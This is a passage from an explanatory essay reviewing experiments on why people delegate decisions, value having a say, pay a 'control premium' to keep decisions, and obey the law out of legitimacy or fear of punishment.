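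When the second person made the unfair choice, she received most of the punishment, and the person who had handed her the choice received little. People also handed over the choice much more often when punishment was possible. Delegating let them get an unfair result while somebody else was punished for it. That is a reason to delegate for the sake of results, so it is weak evidence about someone like Carla, whose choice of restaurant harms nobody.

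Some people will pay to have a coin toss decide for them, even though a coin has no expertise and can't be blamed in the ordinary sense. In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, Marina Agranov and Pietro Ortoleva (2017) asked people to choose between pairs of gambles and sometimes let them pay a small fee to have a coin toss settle the choice. A sizeable minority paid at least once. Indifference can't explain this, because an indifferent person could have picked either gamble for free. Perhaps they found the comparison difficult and felt safer giving each gamble an even chance, or wanted to avoid regretting a choice of their own. Either way, they paid to avoid making a particular choice, as a minority also do in experiments on the control premium, but they still chose when to use the coin.

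### Staying out as a strategy

In *Delegation in the family*, Baland, Boltz and colleagues (2026) argue that a wife may stay out of family decisions because she benefits from doing so. Surveys of families often ask who decides about schooling, health or large purchases, and researchers tend instead to read a wife's absence from these decisions as a sign that she has little power.

In their model, a couple has to choose something, such as a school, and each spouse can learn about the options at a cost $\gamma$. The spouses' ideal choices lie a distance $b$ apart, and a choice that misses a spouse's ideal by some distance costs that spouse the distance squared. Suppose the husband learns about the schools. If the wife leaves the decision to him, he gets his ideal and loses only $\gamma$, while she pays nothing and loses $b^2$. If she learns about them too, they argue. Each then has an even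 chance of getting their way and spends $b^2/4$ on the argument, so her expected loss is

$$\frac{b^2}{2}+\frac{b^2}{4}+\gamma = \frac{3b^2}{4}+\gamma.$$

She does better to stay out whenever $\gamma$ is more than $b^2/4$. For example, if $b$ is 2 and $\gamma$ is 5, staying out costs her 4 and joining in would cost her 8. Her husband, who has the decision right and gets exactly the school he wants, loses 5. He is worse off than she is. The model also implies that couples who decide everything together may be the ones who disagree most. (It assumes that choosing blindly would be worse than giving way, so a spouse who has learned nothing doesn't argue.)

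The researchers tested the model with 332 couples in Belgium and France. Each person first showed how much money they would want instead of a €60 voucher for the couple, such as one for a restaurant or a massage. The difference between the spouses' answers measured how much their preferences differed. Later, one spouse faced a choice between a voucher and an unknown amount of cash. That spouse could pay €5 or €10 to learn the amount, and could either take part in the decision or leave it to the other spouse, who already knew the amount. A spouse who took part had a 50% chance of having their own preference count.

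People left the choice to their partner 63% of the time. Each extra euro on the price of information raised this by 1.5 percentage points, and the effect was just as large when the researchers compared only choices made by the same person. So a fixed tendency to delegate, or a fixed division of labour at home, can't fully explain the results. There is weaker evidence that people delegated because they expected their partner to choose as they would. Across the whole sample, delegation was less common when spouses' preferences were further apart, but this pattern mostly disappeared in the comparisons within each person.

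When both spouses valued the voucher equally, people earned about €2.40 more in rounds they delegated than in rounds they took part in. The advantage was about €1 when their valuations differed by €15, the average, and it would vanish at a difference of around €27. People chose when to delegate, so some of this advantage may reflect which decisions they gave away.

Baland and colleagues ran a simpler version with 482 couples in Benin, where only the husbands could delegate. They did so 71% of the time, but about nine percentage points less often when the difference in preferences was greater than the price of information. Husbands also kept more decisions when their wives thought the community disapproved of women who earned more than their husbands. Letting a wife decide may have hurt these men's reputations, regardless of the voucher or the cash.

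Letting a spouse decide may not mean giving up control. In Benin, husbands who delegated more in the game had fewer disagreements with their wives about health decisions, but their wives were somewhat less likely to decide alone how to spend their own income. Baland and colleagues suggest that a controlling husband may leave a decision to his wife because he can rely on her to choose what he wants. They recommend that surveys ask what each spouse wants and what each believes the other wants, as well as who decides. If a wife stays out of a decision even though she expects her husband to choose something she would dislike, she is more likely to be excluded or afraid than to be delegating strategically.

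## Does a say matter when it cannot change the result?

Suppose the official tells Anna that her award is already fixed, and only then asks what happened to her cellar. On the instrumental view, the conversation has no value to her, but on the relational view, she can still learn that the city takes her seriously. The best-known test of this used a work goal instead of a flood award.

### A say after the decision

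Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990), in *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice*, gave 179 male students the task of drawing up schedules. Every student got a goal of 10. With some students, the experimenter first mentioned a goal of 12, heard the student's opinion, and then settled on 10. Others were told the goal was 10 and could comment only afterwards, when it was too late to change it. A third group was given the goal without a say. The researchers also gave students relevant information about the task, irrelevant information or none, which made nine groups of about 20 students each.

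Students who spoke early thought the procedure fairest. Those who spoke too late to change their goal thought it less fair, but still fairer than the students who never spoke. The late speakers are the important group because they had the same goal as the silent students. Relevant information also made the procedure seem fairer.

The researchers also asked the students how much control they felt they had over the goal. Early speakers felt the most control, late speakers less, and those with no say the least. The researchers then ran a *mediation analysis*, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, to test whether a say seems fair only because it gives people a feeling of control. That feeling accounted for some of the effect of voice on perceived fairness, but not all of it. Among students who felt equally in control, those who had spoken still found the procedure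 fairer. The researchers concluded that people have both instrumental and non-instrumental reasons for wanting a say.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds, partly because the early speakers saw the goal drop from 12 schedules to 10 after they spoke. They may have been pleased to have two fewer schedules to do, so the gap between early and late speakers may reflect the value of getting a lower goal as well as the value of speaking.

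The other problem is that the late speakers should have felt no more control than the silent students, but they did. Perhaps they hoped the experimenter would relent. *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) cites earlier work showing that people who speak after a decision often think they may still affect what they get.

The mediation analysis is supposed to remove the effect of such hopes, but it can do so only as well as the ratings measure them. Suppose a late say raises fairness ratings by one point, entirely because people feel more in control. If 40% of the variation in control ratings within each group is noise, the analysis will remove only 0.6 of the point. The other 0.4 will wrongly look like a non-instrumental effect. The analysis can also remove too much, since a student who feels well treated may report more control for that reason. So the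 1990 results are good evidence that a late say makes a procedure seem fairer, but only moderate evidence that this has nothing to do with influence.

*Action or opportunity* (Avery, 2000), an experiment with 100 undergraduates, found that having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair people thought the procedure was, but actually speaking did not. This suggests that people don't value a say just because they enjoy talking, since those who spoke should then have valued it more than those who kept quiet. People were more likely to speak if they thought it would make a difference. Influence seems to matter more to whether people speak than to whether they want to be asked.

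### Does a say raise people's hopes?

The instrumental view assumes that people with a say expect to do better. According to Hildreth and colleagues, nobody had tested this directly in more than thirty years of research. They asked 129 students to list uses for a cardboard box and promised $5 to the more creative half. Some students then explained in writing why their ideas deserved to win. The others were told that students usually did this but that there was no time for it that day, and they wrote about their home towns instead.

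Half of the students would win whatever anybody wrote, so giving everyone a say could not improve everyone's chances. But students with a say were more confident of winning, by about 0.6 of a standard deviation, and rated the procedure as fairer, at 6.9 against 6.5 on a scale from 1 to 8. Thibaut and Walker would have predicted both results. However, students' confidence of winning was almost unrelated to how fair they thought the procedure was (the correlation was 0.04), and the mediation analysis showed no sign that greater confidence explained the higher fairness ratings.

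A second experiment, with 355 people, separated those who learned that they were missing the usual say from those who never heard of one. It also asked how valued and respected people felt:

| Ratings from 1 to 8 | Had a say | Nobody mentioned a say | Told they would miss the usual say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the procedure | 6.6 | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Felt valued | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.2 |

Having a say again raised people's hopes, but those hopes again didn't explain the fairness ratings. Feeling valued explained much of the difference between people who had a say and people who knew they had lost one. It did not explain the smaller difference between people who had a say and people who had never heard of one, and that difference was only borderline statistically significant. Perhaps people feel insulted when they are passed over but see being asked as normal politeness. That would fit the relational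 view, but it would also mean that some of what researchers call the benefit of voice is the harm of refusing it.

Hildreth and colleagues take their results as support for non-instrumental explanations, but hoping to win is only one instrumental reason to value a say. Like Anna with her photographs, a student who explains her ideas may think the judge will now assess them more accurately. One of the fairness questions was whether the work would be "evaluated fairly", so this belief could have raised the ratings without making anyone more hopeful of winning. The students also had their say before the judging, when it could still have helped them.

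After the results came out, winning mattered more than having a say. Winners' general reactions to the experience averaged 6.2 and losers' averaged 5.5, while people with and without a say differed by about 0.3.

### What people expected

Whether people resent having no say depends partly on whether they expected one. Kees van den Bos and colleagues tested this in *The Consistency Rule and the Voice Effect* (1996). People who expected a say, or who had no particular expectation, thought the procedure fairer when they got one. People led to expect no say thought it less fair when they got one. Leventhal's consistency rule may explain this, because an authority that changes its procedure without warning looks arbitrary. In a later study, van den Bos found that people who know nothing about the procedure tend to judge its fairness by their result.

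Ben may therefore not mind getting a letter if everybody in his city gets one, but he may begin to mind when he learns that Anna got a hearing. This makes it hard to put a single number on the value of a say, since the same half hour with an official could be a courtesy in one city and a basic entitlement in another.

### Being asked and then ignored

Having a say can also leave people worse off than having none. In the late 1970s, the psychologist Robert Folger and colleagues studied people who received an unfair share from a decision-maker. Having a say usually made people more content with their share, but when they learned that others also thought it unfair, having a say could stop helping or even make them angrier. This became known as the *frustration effect*. People who have explained the problem without changing the result can no longer suppose that the decision-maker didn't know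 better.

Economists have found something similar with money at stake. In the experiment in *Don't Ask Me If You Will Not Listen* (Corgnet and Hernán-González, 2014), a principal (the person in charge) could ask an agent which of several payment arrangements they preferred. The agent later decided how much to transfer to the principal. Principals who asked and then followed the agent's choice benefited, while those who asked and ignored the answer provoked bad feeling and received little. Most principals were nonetheless reluctant to change their minds.

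The frustration effect seems to fit the instrumental view, since people are angry that their say had no influence. It fits the relational view about as well, because an official who asks for Anna's opinion and visibly disregards it shows her that he thinks little of it. Separating the two explanations would require a listener who clearly takes the opinion seriously but cannot act on it.

Experiments with the *ultimatum game* come close to testing this question. One player proposes how to divide some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. In *How Does Voice Matter?*, Ong, Riyanto and Sheffrin (2012) let the second player state an opinion beforehand. Players who told the proposer what they wanted then held out for more money than players who told only the experimenter, who had no power over the offer. In another version, by Xiao and Houser (2005), players accepted low offers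 more often if they could write to the proposer after the offer was made.

These two results are among the clearest signs that a say can matter without changing the outcome. Having a say led people to demand more when they addressed someone who could meet their demands, and made them easier to satisfy when they addressed someone who could not. But respect alone does not explain this, because a player who writes an angry note also has a cheaper way to punish a stingy proposer than refusing the money.

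### Kindness measured in money

Giving a fairness rating costs no money, so *How Voice Shapes Reactions to Impartial Decision-makers* (Kleine, Langenbach and Zhurakhovska, 2017) measured how people treated the decision-maker when kindness did cost them money. The researchers put 264 people, mostly students, into groups of three in a laboratory in Cologne. Two of the three counted zeros on a screen. One, the main worker, did 12 screens and earned €9 for the pair, and the other did 4 and earned €1. The third person received a flat €5 and had to divide the pair's €10 between them fairly.

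The main worker could claim €9 based on earnings or €7.50 based on screens completed, while an equal split would give each worker €5. In one version, the main worker told the decision-maker which split would be fair. In another, the main worker could add a message of up to 800 characters, and in a third had no say.

The main worker then received another €5 and could give any part of it to the decision-maker. Nobody had known about this in advance, so the decision-maker could not have been trying to earn a gift. Before learning how the €10 had been split, the main worker chose a gift for each of the 21 possible splits.

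| | No say | Stated a fair split | Stated a split and sent a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gift | €0.52 | €1.05 | €0.91 |
| Average gift from women | €0.54 | €1.41 | €1.16 |
| Average gift from men | €0.50 | €0.54 | €0.52 |
| Share of the €10 that main workers expected | €6.67 | €6.14 | €6.15 |
| Felt influence on the split (0 to 10) | 1.9 | 5.6 | 5.0 |

Having a say nearly doubled the gifts, and giving a single number raised them as much as writing an argument. Average gifts were also higher with a say when the split was unfavourable, but the difference was too small to rule out chance when the main worker would get less than a quarter of the money. There was no frustration effect. Main workers may have found it easier to be generous about a bad split they were only imagining.

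People with a say expected slightly less money than the others, so higher expectations cannot explain the gifts. They did believe they had influenced the decision, and at that stage they could have. Kleine and colleagues say they did not design the experiment to test instrumental against non-instrumental explanations, and that someone who values the mere chance of influence would behave in the same way. Main workers with a say finished between €1.25 and €1.40 poorer than those without one, partly because the decision-makers awarded them less and partly because they gave more away.

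To test whether having a say just puts people in a generous mood, the researchers ran two more versions in which the gift went to a hunger charity. Main workers gave about the same amount without a say (€0.92) as with one (€0.99), so the extra kindness seems to be meant for the person who listened. This fits the relational view, but it is odd that main workers were grateful, since the rules of the experiment required the decision-maker to listen.

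The researchers had not predicted the difference between women and men, and found it only when they explored the data. The study included 39 men, about 13 in each of the three versions, and a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed in groups that small. Workplace surveys have given mixed results on whether women react more strongly than men to fair procedures.

### How much is left without influence

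In the 1990 experiment, students who spoke after the decision found the procedure fairer than students who did not speak, and players in the ultimatum game accepted less after talking to someone with no power over the result. A say therefore probably keeps some of its value when it cannot change the result. It also loses some, since students who spoke before the decision gave higher ratings than those who spoke after it, although the lower goal contributed to the difference. Nobody can reliably estimate what share of the value remains, because the students who spoke after the decision still felt some control, and Hildreth's and Kleine's participants all spoke while the decision was open.

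There does not seem to be a large replication of the 1990 experiment from 2020 or later that would settle the question. Meta-analyses of procedural justice tend to pool correlations between perceived fairness and other attitudes, so they cannot separate the effect of having a say from the effect of the influence that usually comes with it.

A better experiment would seal the result in an envelope before anyone speaks, and check that people believe it cannot change. It would vary whether the listener pays attention or reads his email, since the relational view predicts a benefit only from an attentive listener. It would also leave some people unaware that a say was possible, to separate the value of being heard from the hurt of being refused. Finally, it would ask people to pay for a say, which none of these experiments did. If Anna knows that her award is fixed and would still give up $20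 of it to tell the official about her cellar, she values something other than the money.

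## Will people pay to keep a decision?

Economists have mostly measured how much people will pay for the right to make a decision themselves, which is more than having a say in it. In their experiments, people can keep a decision or hand it over to someone who may do as well or better. The premium they pay to keep it, called the control premium, should be zero on the instrumental view and positive on the autonomy view.

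### Betting on oneself

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2012) had people at the University of Delaware bet on quiz answers. Each participant was about to take a quiz of ten logic puzzles, and an anonymous partner was about to take a different one. The participant saw each question in both quizzes for 15 seconds and estimated the chance that the person taking that quiz would get it right. She then made ten choices between two bets. One paid $20 if she got a particular question right, and the other paid $20 if her partner got a particular question right.

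Somebody who only wants the money will bet on whoever seems likelier to succeed. With accurate estimates, people would have bet on themselves half the time, but they did so 59.9% of the time. Most of the difference came from overconfidence, because their own estimates implied that they should bet on themselves 56.4% of the time. The other 3.5 percentage points are the evidence for a control premium, since here people went against their own estimates. (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2016), in *The Intrinsic Value of Control*, quote 64.9% instead of 59.9% from the version published in 2014, which would more than double that remainder.)

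Owens and colleagues estimated the average premium at 8% to 15% of what people expected to earn from the bets, but the most common premium was zero. A little over a quarter of the participants had a positive premium, and some preferred to bet on their partner.

A dislike of ambiguity, like overconfidence, could be mistaken for a taste for control. Participants have a fair idea of how good they are at puzzles but know little about their partners, and many people dislike betting on vague odds. The researchers gave some participants extra information, such as the partner's own estimate, the partner's score on an earlier quiz and how many people had solved the question before. The premium did not clearly shrink as the odds became less vague, so ambiguity is probably not the main cause.

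Regret is harder to rule out, because a participant who bets on her partner may regret the bet if he fails and she then answers her own question correctly.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues chose a task in which people had little reason to be overconfident. In their first experiment, 26 people in London chose between pairs of coloured shapes, one of which would earn them £10. The researchers told them that hidden rules made some shapes better than others, but the winning shape was random. After 120 practice rounds, everybody had been right half the time. They could then let an "advisor" choose for them. The screen showed the advisor's success rate and fee, and on half the rounds using the advisor was worth more than the £5 a person could expect by choosing alone.

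People delegated on only about 30% of rounds. They kept the choice 42% of the time when delegating was the better option, but delegated only 3% of the time when keeping the choice was better. On average, the advisor had to be worth £7.53 before people were as likely to delegate as not, a premium of about £2.50. They put their own success rate at 49.9% on average, so overconfidence can't explain the premium. It was similar (£2.85) on rounds where a wrong choice lost £10 and a right one lost nothing. Regret also seems a weak explanation, since people never learned how any of these rounds turned out.

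In a second experiment, 25 people saw the shapes before deciding whether to delegate. The premium was £4.00, or £3.22 after allowing for some overconfidence.

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues suggest that people knew what they were giving up, because they estimated fairly accurately how often they had made the profitable choice about delegating. But a premium of half the value of the decision or more seems too large to be explained by a desire for control alone. The advisors charged a fee while deciding alone was free, and some people resent paying for advice. Others may still have hoped to work out the hidden rules. The advisors were also computer-generated, and anyone who suspected this had a good reason not to use them.

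### The delegation game

In the experiment that Bartling and colleagues designed, success doesn't depend on skill. One person, the *principal*, starts with the right to run a risky project and can pass it to another, the *agent*. Call them Petra and Alex. Whoever runs the project picks one of two versions of it and buys a chance of success. A chance of $e$ percent costs $0.01e^2$ points, so a 60% chance costs 36 points, and only the person who runs the project pays. The participants play ten such games with different payoffs. In one of them, the payoffs before this cost are:

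| | Petra gets | Alex gets |
|---|---|---|
| Petra's version succeeds | 220 | 190 |
| Alex's version succeeds | 190 | 220 |
| The project fails | 100 | 100 |

If Petra runs the project and wants to earn as much as possible on average, she picks her own version and buys a 60% chance. After paying for it, she has a 60% chance of 184 points and a 40% chance of 64, an average of 136.

If Alex runs it, he will presumably pick his version. Petra then pays nothing. If he buys a chance of $e$ percent, she gets 190 with that chance and 100 otherwise, for an average of $100 + 0.9e$. This is also 136 when $e$ is 40. If Petra cares only about her average earnings, she should be indifferent between running the project and leaving it to an Alex who buys a 40% chance.

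**The minimum-effort rule.** To find the point where Petra is indifferent, the researchers ask her for the lowest chance of success at which she would let Alex take over. Without knowing her minimum, Alex decides what chance he would buy. If it is at least as high as her minimum, he runs the project. Otherwise, she does.

Petra does best to tell the truth. Suppose she is really indifferent at 40 but says 65. If Alex has chosen 50, she keeps the project and expects 136 points, although she would have expected 145 by letting him run it. If she says 30 and Alex has chosen 35, he takes over and she expects 131.5, instead of the 136 she would expect by keeping it. Her answer can't affect what Alex chooses, so she gains nothing by overstating or understating the number.

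**Pricing without control.** Suppose Petra does say 65. She may like being in charge, but she may also dislike risk or care about what Alex earns. In the second half of the experiment, the researchers therefore turn her answers into two lotteries that she simply receives, with no decision about who runs anything:

- The *control lottery* gives her a 60% chance of 184 and a 40% chance of 64, as if she had run the project.
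- The *delegation lottery* gives her a 65% chance of 190 and a 35% chance of 100, as if Alex had just met her minimum.

Both lotteries also pay another participant what Alex would have earned. Petra sees 20 lotteries in random order, two for each game, and doesn't know that they come from her own answers. For each, she states the smallest sure payment she would take instead, called her *certainty equivalent*. A computer then draws a random amount. She gets that amount if it is at least what she asked for, and otherwise plays the lottery, so answering honestly is again her best strategy.

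If Petra goes by averages, she prices the control lottery at 136 and the delegation lottery at 158.5. When she set her minimum, running the project and handing it over were equally attractive to her. Now that control is no longer involved, she thinks the results of handing it over are worth 22.5 points more. Being in charge must have made up the difference. The researchers express this as a share of the value of the control lottery:

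$$\frac{CE(\text{delegation}) - CE(\text{control})}{CE(\text{control})} = \frac{158.5 - 136}{136} \approx 16.5\%.$$

The actual average in the experiment was 16.7%. Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter repeated the experiment in Cologne and got 17.0% (*A Note on Team vs Individual Decision-Making*, 2020). Bartling and colleagues also found that principals valued the decision more when more money was at stake and when their interests conflicted less with the agent's.

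This method removes several rival explanations. Petra buys her chance of success, so it doesn't depend on an ability she might overrate. If she dislikes risk or wants Alex to do well, that affects both her minimum and the prices she puts on the lotteries. Her guess about Alex's effort doesn't matter, because her minimum applies whatever he does. But regret could still explain part of the premium, since she can blame herself for handing over a project but not for receiving a lottery.

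The game is also hard, and a simple mistake could look like a preference for control. Suppose Petra sets her minimum at 60 because she feels that Alex should try as hard as she would. The researchers would conclude that control was worth 18 points to her, or 13%, when she had only misjudged her own interests.

If every principal went by averages and made this mistake, the apparent value of control, calculated from the payoffs, would be 39% in the games where both versions pay the same and zero in those with the sharpest conflict of interest. It would average about 15% over the ten games and, in points, would double when the stakes doubled. This pattern is uncomfortably close to the real results.

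The mistake can't explain the whole result, because Buffat and colleagues found a clearly positive value in all ten games when individuals played, including the four where the mistake would produce a value of zero. Still, people who understood the game perfectly might pay much less than 16.7%.

### Choosing between two equally good options

Freundt and colleagues made the task simpler by asking people to pay for a choice between options they valued equally. Their method has two steps, each with ten quick decisions.

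In the first step, a person, say Dan, repeatedly chooses between two lotteries. Lottery A always gives a 75% chance of 1,600 points and a 25% chance of 600. Lottery B gives a 50% chance of 600 points and a 50% chance of a bigger prize, which a computer program adjusts after each choice. If Dan takes A when the prize is 2,190 and B when it is 2,210, he should like the two about equally at 2,200.

In the second step, Dan will get either lottery A or lottery B with the 2,200 prize. He can choose between them himself or let an anonymous participant choose for him. That participant earns the same amount whichever lottery Dan gets. Choosing for himself sometimes costs Dan points and sometimes earns him a bonus, and the amount varies between decisions. If he cares only about results, he will never pay to choose and will accept any bonus for choosing.

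The researchers ran this online with people from many countries and could use the answers of 1,422 of them:

| | Share of people | Average payment, as a share of the lottery's expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay to choose | 53.8% | 14% |
| Would pay nothing either way | 19.1% | 0% |
| Would pay not to choose | 27.1% | 9% |

The average person paid 67 points to choose, or 5% of what the lottery was worth, counting payments to avoid choosing as negative. The median was 12 points, or about 1%. So most people valued the choice, but many valued it only slightly, and a minority who valued it much more raised the average.

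The 27.1% who gave up money to have a stranger choose are the best evidence in these experiments for the delegation view. The stranger knew nothing useful, and these people could have picked either lottery themselves at no cost. They may have wanted to avoid the effort or the responsibility, as people sometimes do with harder decisions. Nearly half of the sample (46.2%) would not pay anything to choose, which is hard to reconcile with a strong version of the autonomy view.

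The program could not measure Dan's preferences exactly, and if he slightly prefers A, he has a reason to pay for the choice even if he doesn't value choosing itself. For half of the participants, the estimated prize was off by no more than about 25 points on average. An error of 25 points changes the average value of lottery B by 12.5 points, and Dan would lose half of that on average, about 6 points, if a delegate picked at random. Imprecision could therefore explain a good part of the median premium but very little of the 67-point average. Among the 49% of participants who answered most consistently, the errors were about half as large and the average premium was slightly higher, at 76 points.

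Participants' later choices also suggest that they were close to indifferent between the lotteries. Of the 743 who kept the choice and then had to make it, 49.3% picked lottery A. People who said they trusted others paid about as much as people who didn't, so fear of a bad delegate doesn't seem to explain the payments either.

The researchers left out 370 people who had always picked the same lottery or made an extreme choice, because they could not find two lotteries that these people valued equally.

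The average premium of 5% is less than a third of the one that Bartling and colleagues found. Freundt and colleagues think their method excludes other motives better, which is plausible because Dan's task leaves much less room for error than Petra's. But Petra may also have more to enjoy, since she runs a project, plans what to do with it and affects another person's earnings, while Dan picks one of two lotteries that he likes equally.

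### What people are paying for

People who pay to choose may enjoy deciding, or they may dislike having someone else decide for them. To separate these motives, Freundt and colleagues replaced the human delegate with a coin toss for a new group of 195 people. The average premium fell by half, to 33 points. Among the people who answered most consistently, it was 15 points, too little to distinguish from zero.

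This suggests that a large part of the premium comes from not wanting another person to decide. But some people may simply dislike leaving things to chance, and so pay to avoid both the coin and a stranger whose choice is unpredictable. Freundt and colleagues say their experiment can't fully separate this from a wish for autonomy. Dislike of chance alone would not obviously make people pay twice as much to avoid a human, though.

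Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, came to a different conclusion with the delegation game. They compared three kinds of agent. One was a person. Another was a simple computer program that picked its effort at random, with nobody on the receiving end. In between was the same program deciding on behalf of a person who earned the agent's payoff but had no part in the decision. They studied 274 principals in France and Japan, and the average value of control, in points, was roughly:

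| Who would decide instead | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| A person | 41 | 19 |
| A program, on behalf of a person | 42 | 31 |
| A program, with no other person involved | 37 | 41 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that people want *self-reliance*, which means carrying out their own decision, whether or not anybody else is involved. If principals mainly wanted *independence*, meaning freedom from another person's decisions, they should have valued control most when the alternative was a person deciding. If they wanted *power* over others, they should have valued control less when there was no other person to affect. Neither happened in France, and in Japan the differences went, if anything, the other way.

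But Ferreira and colleagues measured self-reliance as the value that remained when the other person was gone, so their measure would also include mistakes. For example, a principal would look self-reliant if she mistakenly demanded as much effort from a computer program as she would make herself. Each group also had only around 40 to 60 principals, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of independence or power. They note that an earlier experiment by Neri and Rommeswinkel, which used a different game, found that independence mattered but power did not.

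The results for teams also suggest that the premium depends on more than how much people like to decide. Buffat and colleagues had 30 pairs of people play the principal together, using a chat window to reach agreement. The pairs' average value of control was 17.6%, about the same as for individuals, although the researchers had expected pairs to concentrate on the money. The value was 8.6% for pairs who were content with how they had worked together and 38.7% for pairs in which at least one member had felt excluded or given up at some point.

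Perhaps people who have little say within their own team become more reluctant to give up what control they have. But it is at least as likely that pairs who discussed the game made fewer mistakes, since members of the discontented pairs more often confirmed a proposal before chatting. Only nine pairs were discontented, and the researchers identified them from a questionnaire after the game instead of creating the conflict themselves.

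Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2024), in *Preference for Control vs. Random Dictatorship*, again had people bet on answers. Students at Lancaster University looked for the cheapest of four baskets of fruit and vegetables. Some chose whether to be paid for their own answer or a partner's. Others chose between being paid for their own answer and a lottery that was equally likely to use their answer or their partner's.

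| Alternative to one's own answer | Chose own answer | Would have, going by their own estimates |
|---|---|---|
| The partner's answer | 66.2% | 53.9% |
| A lottery between the two answers | 52.3% | 53.6% |

People gave up money to avoid depending entirely on their partner, but the preference for control disappeared when the alternative was the lottery. This is odd if people put a fixed value on control. Suppose Ella gives herself a 60% chance of being right and her partner a 64% chance. Sticking with her own answer lowers her chance of being right by four percentage points compared with using her partner's answer, but by only two compared with the lottery, which uses her own answer half the time. If half the control is worth half as much to her, she should make the same choice in both cases. If she minds giving up any control at all, she should be even more inclined to reject the lottery.

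People may be satisfied if their own decision could still count. In the journal version, Estache, Foucart and Georgalos (2025) suggest that people may resist delegation less if they keep this partial control. People may also like the lottery because it spares them from committing to one answer, as a coin toss does for those who pay for one. Either way, Ferreira's explanation is hard to square with the result, because someone who wants to carry out her own decision should object to a lottery that discards it half the time.

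These experiments support different motives, and there may not be a single one. People seem to react to the particular way they would lose control, so what they pay to avoid one way of losing it is a poor guide to what they would pay to avoid another.

### Small stakes and artificial choices

The sums in these experiments are tiny. In the online experiment by Freundt and colleagues, the average premium was worth less than seven pence, which people may spend on a whim. The researchers repeated the experiment with 123 students at the University of Fribourg, where points were worth more. The average premium was 43 points, or about 0.22 Swiss francs, which was not significantly different from the online result. But the median fell to zero, and the share who would pay to choose fell to 45.5%. We can't infer from these results what people would give up to keep control of their pension or their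 medical treatment.

Lotteries are also a strange thing to want control over, since people don't express their personality by picking a 75% chance of 1,600 points. Researchers like them because they can adjust a prize until two lotteries are equally attractive, which they can't do with careers or schools. People might pay a much larger share to make choices that reflect who they are. They might also pay more to escape a choice when a mistake would be terrible, as with the parents in intensive care. The 5% average could therefore be too low for some decisions and have the wrong sign for others.

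The most troubling objection is that the premium seems unrelated to standard psychological measures of autonomy and control. Freundt and colleagues gave 791 participants five such measures, including how much control they thought they had over their lives and how capable they felt. The correlations with the premium ranged from 0.01 to 0.06, and none was statistically significant. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues likewise found that questionnaires on regret, self-esteem and control over one's life did not predict who delegated, although their samples were much smaller.

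Freundt and colleagues reply that these questionnaires measure how much control people believe they have, whereas the premium measures how much they want. That is a good answer for most of the scales, since a person can feel in charge of her life and not care who picks her lottery. It is a weaker answer for the *desirability of control* scale, which measures how much people like to make their own decisions and take the lead. If the premium reflected a general wish to decide for oneself, people who score high on this scale should have paid noticeably more, and they didn't (the correlation was 0.06). Ten decisions about lotteries measure anyone's preferences only roughly, which would weaken any correlation, but wanting to pick a lottery may also have little to do with wanting to run one's own life.

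## Do people obey the law because it seems legitimate or because they fear punishment?

In experiments on the control premium, people can pay to make a decision themselves. A driver who gets a $100 fine cannot buy the right to decide her own case, but she does decide whether to pay the fine and whether to speed again. If fair treatment makes her more law-abiding, procedures affect behaviour that matters far more than the few points at stake in a laboratory experiment.

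Tyler's explanation applies the relational view to law. He argues that people who think the police and courts treat them fairly come to believe that these authorities are entitled to obedience, a belief researchers call *legitimacy*. People who see the authorities this way then tend to obey the law, even when nobody is watching.

The rival explanation is *deterrence*, the idea that people obey because they expect punishment if they don't. In the simplest version, the driver only compares what she gains by speeding with the chance of a fine multiplied by its size, so it makes no difference whether the officer is polite. If speeding saves her time worth $8, a 10% chance of a $100 fine will slow her down, but a 5% chance won't.

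### The Chicago study

Tyler's best-known evidence comes from a survey in Chicago, which he published in 1990 as *Why People Obey the Law*. Hamilton (1991), in *Understanding Legal Compliance*, describes how it worked. Interviewers telephoned a random sample of 1,575 residents in the spring of 1984 and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. (The 652 people whose views on fairness came up earlier were those in the first round who had recently had a personal stake in dealings with the police or courts.)

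The residents said how often they broke everyday laws, such as those against speeding, littering and shoplifting. They also said how likely they thought punishment was, whether they considered the offences morally wrong, and how much they trusted the authorities and felt obliged to obey them. In *Obeying the Law in America*, Tyler ranks personal morality as the strongest influence on compliance, followed by legitimacy and then the perceived risk of punishment. He concentrated on legitimacy because authorities can change it more easily than they can change people's morals.

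Interviewing the same people twice lets a researcher check whether a bad experience with the police comes before a loss of respect for them. But Hamilton warns that Tyler's causal models are theories about the data, and that other models might fit equally well. The analyses that use both rounds also have the smallest samples, because only 291 people in the second round had had a recent encounter in which something was at stake.

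People also reported their own offences. Someone who wants to look respectable may understate how often he speeds and exaggerate his regard for the police, so the two answers could be correlated even if legitimacy had no effect on behaviour. Tyler, in *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice*, answers this with a study of Australians arrested for drunk driving. According to police records, 3.3% of those who saw the law as highly legitimate were arrested again within two years, compared with 15.6% of those who did not. Using police records deals with the problem of dishonest answers, but it doesn't show that legitimacy prevented further offences, because someone with a serious drinking problem may both resent the law and be more likely to break it again.

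A survey of 1,653 New Yorkers gave results similar to Chicago's, with legitimacy at least as important for compliance as the risk of punishment. Legitimacy mattered even more for cooperation, such as helping the police identify criminals. This makes sense, since the police can hardly fine people for not volunteering information, as they can for speeding.

### Why certainty matters more than severity

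The best evidence for deterrence comes from places where the police suddenly became more or less visible. After terrorists bombed a Jewish centre in Buenos Aires in July 1994, the government posted guards outside Jewish and Muslim institutions across the city. Rafael Di Tella and Ernesto Schargrodsky found that car theft fell by about 75% on the guarded blocks compared with unguarded ones, but changed little or not at all a block or two away. The government had chosen the blocks because of terrorism, so earlier differences in car theft are unlikely to explain the result. Legitimacy can't easily explain it either, because thieves would have to respect the law more on one block than on the next.

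Tyler and colleagues accept that deterrence can work. They agree, for example, that sending many officers to high-crime areas reduces crime there in the short term. But they object that police forces rarely have the resources to keep this up, and that police rely on threats when they could also build legitimacy.

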